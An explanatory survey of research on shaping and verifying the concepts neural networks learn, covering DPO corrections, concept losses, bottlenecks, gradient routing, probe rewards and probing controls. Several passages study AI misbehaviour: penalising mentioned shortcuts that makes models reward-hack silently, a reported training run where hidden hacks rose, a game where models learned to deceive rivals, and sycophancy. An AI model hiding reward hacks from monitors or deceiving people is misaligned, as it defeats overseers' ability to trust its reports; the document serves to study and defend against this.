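Formatting was a harder test because different kinds of formatting tend to occur together. DPO on the original Dolci data made the model use more bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and long dashes. Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress one of these at a time and counted all five with a text search, so the result didn't depend on another model's judgment.

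Reward shaping and token filtering worked best overall, but most methods also reduced formatting they didn't target. For example, a linear probe for bold text behaved more like a probe for elaborate style in general. SAE features were more specific but suppressed less of the target. This may be because an SAE has separate features for bold text in different contexts, so subtracting only some of them leaves the rest of the incentive in place.

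Bhalla and colleagues also tried to restore refusals of harmful requests in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Reward shaping again did best, as the only method that fairly consistently increased these refusals without making the models refuse harmless requests more often. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so they left it out of the reported results.

At first, steering worked poorly there. Steering on the chosen answers weakened the refusal direction's effect on the trained model, perhaps because the model had learned to counteract the added vector. It worked better to add the refusal direction on the rejected answers, some of which were refusals of harmful requests. The steering then accounted for part of what the data taught the model to avoid, which left less reason to weaken refusals in general.

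The methods worked much less well on behaviours tied to particular requests. For made-up links, sycophancy about physics, questionable fan fiction and knowledge of benchmarks, the best method reduced the behaviour on average, but only the reduction in made-up links was statistically significant. Filtering out the fan fiction examples didn't stop DPO from increasing that behaviour. Similar examples were far more common in the supervised fine-tuning data, so other pairs in the DPO data may have strengthened a behaviour the model already had.

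General sycophancy was already high before DPO. Stronger reward shaping returned it roughly to that level but no lower, and eventually reduced the model's accuracy on other tasks. In principle, a large enough correction should push sycophancy lower, as in the example with the 90 percent flattering answer. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too little information about general sycophancy for the correction to reduce it further. Developers might do better to correct the earlier training stage.

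### Concepts nobody listed and behaviour a penalty can hide

All of these methods need a target concept, and people may not have identified the unwanted one. In Tan and colleagues' experiment on unusual tastes, none of the answers were harmful, yet a prompt about malice prevented much of the misalignment. Someone reading those answers, on topics such as recorder solos, would have had little reason to list malice as a concept to remove. An SAE-based audit is similarly limited because it can find only differences that the SAE's features capture. Any unlisted concept that earns reward stays in the formula for $\pi^*$, and training will continue to favour it.

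A correction can also target the visible signs of a behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. Suppose that before training, a model solves a task honestly 50 percent of the time, takes a shortcut and mentions it 40 percent of the time, and takes the shortcut silently 10 percent of the time. Shortcuts earn a reward of 1 and honest solutions 0. With $\beta = 1$, training leads to 27 percent honest solutions, 58 percent open shortcuts and 15 percent silent ones. If developers subtract 2 from the reward whenever the model mentions a shortcut, training instead leads to 54 percent honest solutions, 16 percent open shortcuts and 30 percent silent ones. Shortcuts are less common overall, but silent ones are twice as common, and anyone who reads only the model's explanations would miss most shortcuts. Subtracting 1 from the reward for every shortcut, mentioned or not, would remove the incentive,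 but developers would have to detect the silent ones.

Google saw a similar effect in a small training run outside its production models, according to a passage from its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). When training acted directly on the model's written reasoning, terms related to reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while they stayed roughly constant in a comparable run with the reasoning hidden. During the first run, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

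## Training a network toward a human concept directly

Developers can add the intended concept to training if they can specify it, for example through people's judgments of similarity, sets of synonyms, or labels for part of the data. This can help because removing the incentive for an unwanted concept doesn't guarantee that a network will form the intended one. Some of these methods may create a concept the network lacked, while others move an existing concept, give it more weight, or use it where it already is.

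### AligNet: matching human judgments of similarity

A vision network may represent a lizard as similar to plants because the photographs share colours and textures, while people group it with other animals. Odd-one-out tests had revealed many such differences, and people's answers could in principle be used to train networks. But THINGS, the main collection of answers, covers only a few thousand images. Lampinen and Greff (2025) explain in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* that powerful networks fine-tuned directly on so few images overfit and lose many of their earlier skills.

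Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, avoid this by first building a teacher that imitates people. They freeze a SigLIP network and learn only a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$, which turn each representation $x$ into $Wx + b$. For three pictures $i$, $j$ and $k$, the teacher's probability that $i$ and $j$ are the most similar pair is

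$$q_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}, \qquad S_{ij} = (Wx_i + b)^\top (Wx_j + b)$$

and the third picture is then the odd one out. Training brings these probabilities close to estimates of how often people would choose each pair. A penalty keeps $W$ near a multiple of the identity matrix, so that pictures that were close neighbours mostly remain so.

The teacher then judges new triplets from ImageNet. Muttenthaler and colleagues group the photographs into clusters and always draw two from one cluster and one from another. This produces AligNet, a dataset of millions of simulated judgments about a million images. They use it to fine-tune other networks, the students, with the loss

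$$L = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{s=1}^{B} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_s^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_s^{\text{student}}\big) + \lambda \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

where $B$ is the number of triplets in a batch, $p_s$ holds the three pair probabilities for triplet $s$, and $\theta_0$ is the student's weights before fine-tuning. Suppose the teacher's similarities are 2 for a lizard and a cow, 1 for the lizard and a fern, and 0 for the cow and the fern. Its probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A student with similarities of 1, 1 and 0 can't decide whether the lizard belongs with the cow or the fern, and its loss on this triplet is 0.12. It can lower the loss by moving the lizard toward the cow or away from the fern.

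The researchers collected odd-one-out choices from 473 participants to test the students against real people. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, the original networks agreed with the majority answer 36 to 57 percent of the time, and the students agreed 66 to 69 percent of the time. A single participant agreed with the majority of the others 62 percent of the time. On fine distinctions within a category, most of the original networks scored between 46 and 58 percent, and the students scored between 59 and 63 percent, below the 66 percent for people. The students were also less certain on triplets that people took longer to answer.

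The students improved at other tasks too. With one labelled example per class, they classified images better than the original networks in 32 of 40 comparisons. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that people tend to classify correctly but networks don't, accuracy rose for every network, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

Some of the gain on broad categories comes from how the researchers chose the triplets. Two pictures in each triplet always came from the same cluster, so the triplets mostly trained the students to keep broad groups together. Lampinen and Greff write that the students learned the human hierarchy of categories without explicit supervision. The students had no category labels, but the clusters supplied some of the same information.

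AligNet also gives each pair of pictures a single similarity score, whereas people's judgments depend on context. A horse is more like a cow if the question is about animals and more like a car if it is about transport. Matching people's similarity judgments also doesn't ensure that a network learns as people do. Demircan and colleagues found that earlier methods of aligning representations with people didn't consistently improve predictions of people's choices in learning tasks.

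### Training language models on sets of words

Next-token prediction treats "mom" as an error if the writer used "mother". Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, proposed training language models to predict the concept behind both words. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, developed this into a loss for nouns, verbs and adjectives. If $T^*$ is the set containing the actual word and its synonyms in that context, the loss at that position is

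$$L = -(1 - \lambda) \log p(t_{\text{actual}}) - \lambda \log \sum_{t \in T^*} p(t)$$

Suppose a model reading the complaint about the boiler gives "appalling" a probability of 0.3 and "dreadful" 0.2, and the customer wrote "appalling". With $\lambda = 0$, the gradient raises the score of "appalling" in proportion to 0.7 and lowers that of "dreadful" in proportion to 0.2. With $\lambda = 1$, it raises both scores, in proportion to 0.3 and 0.2 respectively, and lowers the scores of all words outside the set.

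Building the synonym sets requires almost no human input. The candidates for each set are the model's own 100 most probable next tokens. Zhang and colleagues either kept the candidates whose representations were similar to that of the actual next word, or had an instruction-tuned version of the model choose the synonyms. People only spot-checked the results.

Nine models of 1 to 8 billion parameters were trained on about two million tokens each. Compared with next-token training on the same text, concept training brought the models' representations closer to people's ratings of how similar two sentences are. It also improved text classification and answers to science questions, but not performance on commonsense tasks. Training with random sets of words, or on copies of the text with synonyms swapped in, didn't work as well. Concept training left the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary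 text than next-token training did. Their perplexity, a measure of prediction error over all tokens, was 1 to 2 points higher, though about the same as before either kind of training.

To check whether some of the benefit came from emphasizing meaningful words rather than from the sets, the researchers gave nouns, verbs and adjectives five times the usual weight in next-token training. These models predicted those words better than the concept-trained models did, but their representations matched people's similarity ratings less well. The sets therefore seem to improve the match with those ratings.

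The evidence on other tasks is weaker. *Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) replaced the sets that each model generates with a fixed list of 9,061 concepts that works for every model. One concept contains "safety", "protection" and "security". The loss compares the probability the model gives each concept with a target based on the synonyms that fit the sentence. Compared with next-token training, it raised scores by 0.5 to 1.9 points on science questions and by 0.5 to 1.0 on sentiment tasks. But models did about equally well on these tasks when training put the same extra weight on the actual word alone. Models trained with the concept loss still gave synonyms more probability, and their overall perplexity worsened less.

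A fixed list also makes the loss less sensitive to context. In a sentence about sun safety, training slightly raised the score of "security" because it belongs to the same concept as "safety", even though the language model used to screen synonyms had rejected it.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

With a concept bottleneck, developers decide which concepts an answer may depend on. In the original version for images, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, one network estimates whether each named concept is present, such as a curled tail or pointed ears. A second network sees only those estimates and predicts the breed. People have to label the concepts as well as the breed in the training photographs. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three ways to train the two networks. Developers can train the second on the true concept labels, train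 it on the first network's estimates once that network is finished, or train both at once with

$$L = L_{\text{breed}} + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept } j}$$

A person can then see which concepts led to an answer and correct any wrong estimates. But each estimate is a number between 0 and 1, and it can carry information unrelated to the concept it is named after, a problem researchers call leakage.

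Suppose half the dogs are huskies and half are malamutes, all have curled tails, and only the huskies stand in snow. If the named concepts don't separate the breeds, the first network can give "curled tail" a value of 0.99 in snow and 0.90 elsewhere. Both values correctly indicate a curled tail, but the second network can use the difference to predict the breed. This adds only 0.048 to the average concept loss and can lower the breed loss by 0.69, so it lowers the total loss unless $\lambda$ is above about 14. Using 0.98 instead of 0.90 adds even less to the concept loss, and $\lambda$ would have to exceed 130.

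Accurate concept estimates therefore don't rule out leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one kind, task leakage, by comparing the information about the answer $Y$ in an estimate $\hat C_i$ with the information in the true concept $C_i$:

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

In the example, the true label says nothing about the breed, because every dog has a curled tail, but the estimate reveals it completely.

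Rounding each estimate to 0 or 1, which creates the kind of "hard" bottleneck discussed in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), would stop this form of leakage. However, *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that weaker leakage can still occur with yes-or-no concepts. A strict bottleneck also discards anything useful that nobody named, which often lowers accuracy, according to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026). Some designs therefore add a second path from the input to the answer, but then the answer may not depend on the named concepts at all. In a comparison in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the design with almost no measured leakage predicted the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

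Language models need far more concepts than a dog classifier does. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters and more than 33,000 named concepts. Another network labels passages of the training text with these concepts. In a small study, people rated how well each concept's name fitted the words associated with it. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for human-written names.

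Steerling-8B splits the representation $h$ before its last layer into three parts, so that the score of token $y$ is

$$\text{score}(y) = g(y)^\top (n + u + r)$$

where $n$ is a weighted sum of directions for named concepts, $u$ is a similar sum for unnamed ones, $r$ is whatever remains, and $g(y)$ is the last layer's weights for the token. The training loss has four terms:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{indep}}$$

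The first loss term trains the model to fill in masked tokens. The second compares the named concepts with the labels. Since a label covers a whole passage, the model only has to detect the concept somewhere in it. The third trains the unnamed concepts to reconstruct what the named ones miss, and the last penalises correlation between the two groups. To limit leakage, the developers also replace the model's concept estimates with the true labels on some training steps, especially early on.

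Steerling-8B scored within about 10 percent of the average score of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Madsen and colleagues also compared smaller models with and without the concept layer and found that the performance lost by adding the layer didn't grow with scale.

It is less clear how much the model's predictions depend on the named concepts. The researchers report the share of each prediction that comes from concepts rather than from $r$, but this share includes unnamed concepts, so a model that relied only on those could get a perfect score. The penalty on correlation also misses nonlinear relations, so the unnamed part could still contain information about a named concept.

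*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) has the model learn its own concept dimensions at several layers instead of using a list of concepts. This avoids labelling, but someone then has to work out what each dimension represents.

### Gradient routing

Developers can also control which part of a network learns something. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) describes a method in which each training example updates only a chosen part of the network, while the loss can stay the same. The simplest demonstration uses an autoencoder, which compresses an image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then reconstructs it. The researchers wanted the first 16 numbers to represent the digits 0 to 4 and the other 16 to represent 5 to 9.

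If $z$ is the vector of 32 numbers, the decoder receives

$$\tilde z = m \odot z + (1 - m) \odot \mathrm{sg}(z)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry and sg is the stop-gradient operator. For a 3, the mask $m$ is 1 for the first 16 numbers and 0 for the rest. The decoder still sees all 32 numbers, since $\tilde z$ and $z$ have the same values, but the reconstruction error changes the encoder only through the first half. The only human input is the label that determines the mask. The researchers also penalised the size of the numbers in $z$ to encourage the halves to specialise.

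To check the result, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct all ten digits from the second half alone. It reproduced 5 to 9 well but gave nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Withholding examples wouldn't have been enough to separate the digits this way, because an ordinary autoencoder trained on only five of the digits can reconstruct the other five quite well.

Cloud and colleagues then trained a language model with 303 million parameters so that, when the next word was "California", the gradient passed through only one number in the representation at the middle layers. Increasing that number after training made the model write about California. But the words most closely aligned with it also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers hadn't routed there. They call this effect absorption. It helps when labels are incomplete, because related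 examples end up in the same place without a label. It is a drawback for someone who wants a precise concept, because the labeled examples don't determine how broad the learned concept will be.

Later work has mostly used routing to gather unwanted knowledge in a part of the network that developers can delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) did this with biology in a model trained on Wikipedia, which needed about 6 percent more computing power to reach the same general performance. Unlabelled examples of the target topic also mainly updated the designated part, which helps explain absorption. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gave each of several subjects its own removable module. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, removing a module had nearly the same effect as leaving that subject out of the training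 data. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to reinforcement learning in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

### Using a model's own features as a reward

A language model's internal representations often indicate whether a claim is likely to be right more accurately than the model's answers do when it is asked. Prasad and colleagues used this to reduce hallucinations in the open model Gemma-3-12B. They trained probes on the model's representations and used the probes' outputs as part of the reward.

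The process begins with detection. The model writes long answers to factual questions, one probe finds the stretches of text that make a checkable claim, and another estimates whether each claim is a hallucination. In the second stage, the model sees a suspicious claim again in a separate context and chooses to maintain it, retract it or correct it. Two more probes then grade the retractions and corrections, and the reward is

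$$r = p_{\text{probe}} \times s_{\text{legible}} \times s_{\text{on topic}}$$

where $p_{\text{probe}}$ is the probe's estimate that the response resolves the problem, and the original model judges legibility and relevance. Because the terms multiply, an illegible correction earns little however highly the probe rates it. Finally, reinforcement learning raises this reward.

The probes learned from labels produced by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web. The researchers estimate that rewards from the probes for the first 300 training steps cost about \$3,800, compared with \$344,000 if Gemini had graded every response.

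Together, these steps reduced hallucinations by 58 percent when the system chose the best of 32 possible responses to each suspicious claim. The trained model made fewer false claims in the first place, which accounted for 10 percentage points, and retractions and corrections that resolved false claims accounted for 13. The largest part, 35 points, came from inserting the responses into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.

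So most of the improvement requires the probes to keep running after training. The original model, with the same monitoring and its own corrections inserted, achieved a reduction of about 30 percent. The 10 points aren't a result of saying less, because the trained model averaged 63.4 checkable claims per answer and the original averaged 63.6. The trained model also did about as well as the original on standard tests.

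Optimising against a detector can teach a model to avoid detection instead of changing its behaviour. To reduce this risk, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the trained model's text, so the trained model couldn't earn a higher reward just by changing its internal activity. It could still have learned to write false corrections that the probes rated highly, but the shares of successful corrections and successful retractions both rose during training. The researchers caution that this might not hold with more optimisation.

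Gemini also graded the final results, so any mistake it made consistently in both labeling and grading would be counted as a success. The researchers checked some of its judgments by hand. The probes may also track the model's confidence more closely than the truth. If so, they would miss false claims that the model represents as well-supported. In the final tests, the probes caught only 56 percent of hallucinations.

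### Whether the concept is new

The AligNet teacher can't contain a concept that the frozen SigLIP network lacked, because a linear change can only reweight, mix or discard what is already in the representation. The students might gain new concepts, since fine-tuning changes all their weights, but their better results with one labelled example don't prove that they do. With so little data, a classifier depends heavily on which properties dominate the representation, so giving "animal" more weight than "green" would help even if the network already represented both. Probes fitted to many examples before and after fine-tuning would be a better test.

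Concept training also seems to strengthen what a language model already represents, since Zhang and colleagues include a synonym in a set only if a model gives it a fairly high probability. The effect on similarity ratings was almost as large when they applied the concept loss to one word per passage, or used a quarter of the training texts. A model learning word meanings from scratch would probably need more training than that.

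A bottleneck most clearly pushes a network to form new concepts, because the network has to make each named concept readable, even one it would not otherwise have learned. But in a model as large as Steerling-8B, next-token or masked-token training would probably have produced many of the 33,000 concepts anyway. For those, the bottleneck mainly gives each one a known direction. Gradient routing similarly moves a concept to a chosen place, but the concept still comes from the data and the ordinary loss. Feature rewards rely on a concept that is already readable and change the model's behaviour to fit it.

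A designer should fit a probe for the intended concept before choosing a training method. If a simple probe can detect the concept reliably, giving the concept more weight or using it as a reward may be enough. If not, training probably requires new labels or different data.

None of these methods removes the human simulator problem. In the vault example, developers could add a bottleneck concept called "diamond in the room", but people would label it from the same videos.

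## How to check which concept was formed

The quickest way to find out which concept a network formed is to test it on inputs for which the candidate concepts imply different outputs. This test requires only the network's outputs, so an evaluator can run it before examining any representations.

### Conflict inputs

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a reward model scores answers by quality or by length. The test set has 1,000 pairs of answers, and people have judged which answer in each pair is better. In 900 pairs, the better answer is also longer. The other 100 are conflict inputs, because the shorter answer is better.

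| Scorer | Correct on the 900 ordinary pairs | Correct on the 100 conflicts | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 900 | 0 | 90% |
| Quality only, with one mistake in ten | 810 | 90 | 90% |
| Length and quality mixed | 900 | 50 | 95% |

The first two scorers have the same overall accuracy but use different concepts. The mixed scorer gives 1 point to the longer answer and between 0 and 2 points to the better answer, depending on how much better it is. In ordinary pairs, the same answer gets all the points. In conflicts, the better answer wins only if it gets more than 1 point, which happens half the time if all values between 0 and 2 are equally likely. This scorer has the highest overall accuracy even though it relies heavily on length.

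An evaluator can distinguish the mixed scorer from one that guesses, even though it gets 50 percent on the conflicts, because a scorer that guessed would also get about half of the ordinary pairs wrong. The mixed scorer's mistakes also all occur where the two answers are close in quality, which an evaluator can check by sorting the conflicts by how strongly people preferred the better answer.

If a scorer gets 50 of 100 conflicts right, the 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy is about 40 to 60 percent. A random sample of 100 pairs from this collection would contain only about ten conflicts, and getting 5 of 10 right gives an interval of 19 to 81 percent. Even a scorer that got all ten wrong might have a true accuracy as high as 31 percent. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way takes nearly 400 conflicts, so evaluators usually have to write or search for them.

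A perfect score on these conflicts would rule out length but not other proxies. If the shorter answers also had tidier formatting, a scorer that relied on formatting would pass. The test also requires someone to know which answer is better, so it can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator in cases that people get wrong.

### Control tasks for probes

A scorer that fails on the conflicts may still represent quality without giving it enough weight. A probe can help check this, but a flexible probe may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed using a control task to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes read each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the representations of an early language model called ELMo. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary has a randomly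 chosen tag that stays the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always be an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising the tag for each word.

A linear probe was 97.2 percent accurate on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, while a small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the neural network, so the neural network's high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better, since the linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points).

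Barez and colleagues still describe control tasks as a baseline for probes, but selectivity scores have limits. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task may be trivial, because a lookup table can solve it for every word in the training set. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read an untrained network. Low selectivity may therefore mean that the representation preserves word identity well, not that the probe is too flexible.

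An untrained network is a useful second control because it shows how much a probe can read before the objective has any effect. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), probes for 164 concepts had a median accuracy of 0.653 on an untrained language model and 0.50 with shuffled labels. On the first saved version after training began, the median was already 0.998. The probes clearly detected an effect of training, but their scores were too close to the maximum to rank later versions.

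### Probes on conflict cases and new domains

These controls don't help if two concepts have the same labels in the probe's training data. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma-2-9B to play a game in which the prompt gives it a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model earned a reward for telling an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true bit and the rewarded answer are always the same, so a probe fitted to those trials could be detecting either one.

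Jayabahu measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random example of one class higher than a random example of the other. Random guessing gives 0.5. When the model spoke to a rival, the probe fitted to trials with an ally ranked the true bit almost perfectly backwards, with an average AUROC of 0.006 over three training runs. Probes fitted to both kinds of trial scored 1.000. Someone who saw only the first result might conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth.

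The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and it may have just read a copy of the bit from the prompt. Still, the truth could be read from the network's activations all along. Evaluators should therefore include conflict cases in a probe's training data as well as its test data.

Fitting a new probe for each condition can also lead researchers to mistake a change in the probe for a change in the network. With one version of the instructions to Llama-3.1-8B, a newly fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 on rival trials, while a probe fitted under different instructions scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both were perfectly accurate on ally trials. Reusing one probe avoids this error, but it works only for a single network and its close descendants, because separately trained networks can use different coordinates.

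A probe for a broad concept such as truth also needs tests in new domains. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five kinds of truth, including facts, logic and events in fiction. Each probe scored above 0.95 in its own domain and worked well in the other four. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model had changed its answer to match the user's. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, so the failure does not show that the model lacked a general direction for truth.

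Post-training seems to have made probes transfer less well to sycophantic lies. Probes trained on four of the other kinds of truth reached 0.74 on these lies in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model. A probe that passes its tests on a pretrained model therefore needs testing again after fine-tuning.

### Changing a feature and watching the output

Even a probe that works in every domain may detect something the network doesn't use. When Ying and colleagues steered the model along the truth direction shared by all domains, its answers got slightly worse, while steering along directions specific to one domain improved its confidence in correct answers. The model may make little use of the shared direction when it answers, even though a probe can detect it.

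A successful intervention on one feature doesn't show that the choice depends on that feature alone. Suppose the mixed scorer prefers one answer to another by 2 points, 1 from quality and 1 from length. If an evaluator changes the quality feature so that it contributes −3, the lead becomes −2 and the scorer chooses the other answer, so the quality feature can control the choice. But if the evaluator deletes the quality feature, the original answer still leads by 1 because of length. Deleting length instead doesn't change the choice either; the scorer loses its preference only when both are deleted.

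When either of two features is enough to produce an output, deleting only one may leave the output unchanged. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls this overdetermination and explains that testing one component at a time will systematically miss such causes. Evaluators can look for them by deleting suspected features both separately and together, and by repeating the deletions on inputs where the features, such as length and quality, support different answers.

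Other parts of a network can also respond to a deletion. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one layer of attention heads in a language model was disabled, a later layer appeared to take over its function. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) gives a different explanation. It studied how four models judge statements true or false, and found components that always push against the main signal in proportion to its strength. If the main signal adds 5 to an output and an opposing component subtracts 2, the total is 3. Deleting the signal also removes the opposition, so the output falls by 3 instead of 5, as if another component had made up for part of the loss.

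Of the 81 downstream components tested, 52 counteracted the signal and 16 reinforced it. The sample included only components associated with words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Under either explanation, the drop after deleting a feature can understate how much that feature contributes.

Interventions can also give a positive result for a feature the network doesn't use. Suppose a representation has two numbers. The first is 1 for a husky and −1 for a wolf, but later layers ignore it. Later layers respond to the second, but it is 0 for both animals. A husky is therefore $(1, 0)$ and a wolf is $(-1, 0)$, and the output is the same for both. Now replace only the husky's component along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ with the wolf's:

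$$(1, 0) + \left(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2} - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\right) v = (0, -1)$$

The change in the second number changes the output, so $v$ appears to carry the distinction between the animals. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes this as activating a dormant pathway and reports examples in language models, although other researchers dispute its interpretation of one case. Replacing the husky's whole representation with the wolf's would have left the output unchanged, so comparing the two results can expose the error.

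### Retraining with only the objective changed

None of these tests shows whether the objective caused the network to form the concept. To find out, an evaluator can run them all on networks that differ only in their training objective. Training these networks takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to do this last, and for large models it may be possible only with smaller versions.

Suppose five seeds under each objective give these accuracies on the conflict inputs:

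| Seed | Objective A (%) | Objective B (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 58 | 18 |
| 2 | 55 | 66 | 11 |
| 3 | 62 | 71 | 9 |
| 4 | 48 | 60 | 12 |
| 5 | 70 | 75 | 5 |

The average difference is 11 points. If the ten runs are unrelated, its standard error is about 6 points, so the difference could plausibly be chance. If each seed gives both networks the same starting weights and the same order of examples, the evaluator can analyse the differences within each row, and the standard error falls to about 2 points. More conflict inputs would make each network's score more precise but wouldn't reduce the variation between seeds. With one run per objective, the evaluator might have compared A's fifth run with B's first and concluded that A was better.

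When comparing objectives, ordinary training settings also have to match. Jayabahu trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same game with different step sizes and batch sizes. One learned to deceive rivals, while the other gave them the same answer regardless of the bit's value. Probes fitted on ally trials had AUROCs of 0.056 and 0.815, respectively, on rival trials. If the copies had also used different objectives, a researcher could easily have attributed this gap to the objective.

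### Easy features take up more of the representation

A network can use two concepts equally well while one is much more prominent in its representation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small four-layer networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Each network had to compute an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard feature, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The features were independent and had separate outputs. Across ten random seeds, the networks computed both features perfectly on new lists.

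Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. If $h$ is the representation minus its average, $f$ is the feature's value (also minus its average), and $W$ gives the best linear prediction of $h$ from $f$, the share is

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - Wf \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h \rVert^2}$$

*Representation biases*, the follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one about 5 percent.

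Part of the gap arises because networks learn the easy feature first. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways, which spreads the feature over more directions. The gap disappeared when the researchers taught the hard feature first and also counted all the patterns of the four relevant inputs.

Features that were rarer in the training data also explained less variance. The bias isn't universal. In one image task, networks with connections that skip layers represented shape more strongly than colour, even though colour was easier to learn.

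The hard feature is important even though it accounts for a small share of the variance. Adding or subtracting a feature's direction could reverse the network's answer about that feature on every test input without affecting its answer about the other feature. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change than reversing the answer about the easy one.

Methods that look for large variation, most clearly PCA, can miss a concept the network uses. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two principal components, the network's output was still perfect for the easy feature but at chance for the hard one, which needed at least four components.

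Similarity measures have the same problem. As in the earlier CKA example, a network that represents two features can look almost identical to one that represents only the stronger feature, and almost unrelated to one that represents only the weaker. In the 2025 follow-up, networks that computed both features also looked very similar under RSA to those that computed only the easy one.

Lampinen and colleagues expect SAEs to favour high-variance features too, because the SAE loss rewards accurate reconstruction. The penalty that limits how many features are active can also remove a weak feature completely, as in the crosscoder example.

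This matters when checking for an intended concept because the concept is often harder to compute than its proxy, as quality is harder to compute than length. A PCA plot or a list of SAE features might show only the proxy even if the network uses both. The 2025 paper points out that researchers often use such tools to choose what to intervene on, so their interventions can miss the same features.

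The imbalance can also affect later training. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the networks' representations to predict a label that the two features predicted equally well. On inputs where the features disagreed, the classifiers strongly favoured the easy feature if both had been highly predictive during training.

### Chess concepts that fade in deeper layers

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) drew a much stronger conclusion from a drop in probe accuracy, namely that the deeper layers of a chess model drift toward "alien" representations. Their NeurIPS paper, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Using expert-labelled positions, they fitted three kinds of probe for six human concepts, such as control of the centre and knight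 outposts (strong, protected squares for a knight). The probes were up to 85 percent accurate in early layers, but by layer 15 of 18 their accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 percent.

The study also tested the probes on Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings no longer help. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. Probes trained on standard chess were less accurate on these positions for every concept. For knight outposts, the best probe's accuracy fell from 83.6 to 72.4 percent. The study describes the drops as 10 to 20 percent, but in its detailed results they range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points.

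The model also plays Chess960 much worse than standard chess, which fits the suggestion that its concepts depend on familiar positions. But the probes were also trained on standard positions, so they may rely on cues that don't carry over to Chess960 even if the model's concept does. Probes trained only on Chess960 also scored low, but 240 positions is very little data for representations of 1,024 numbers.

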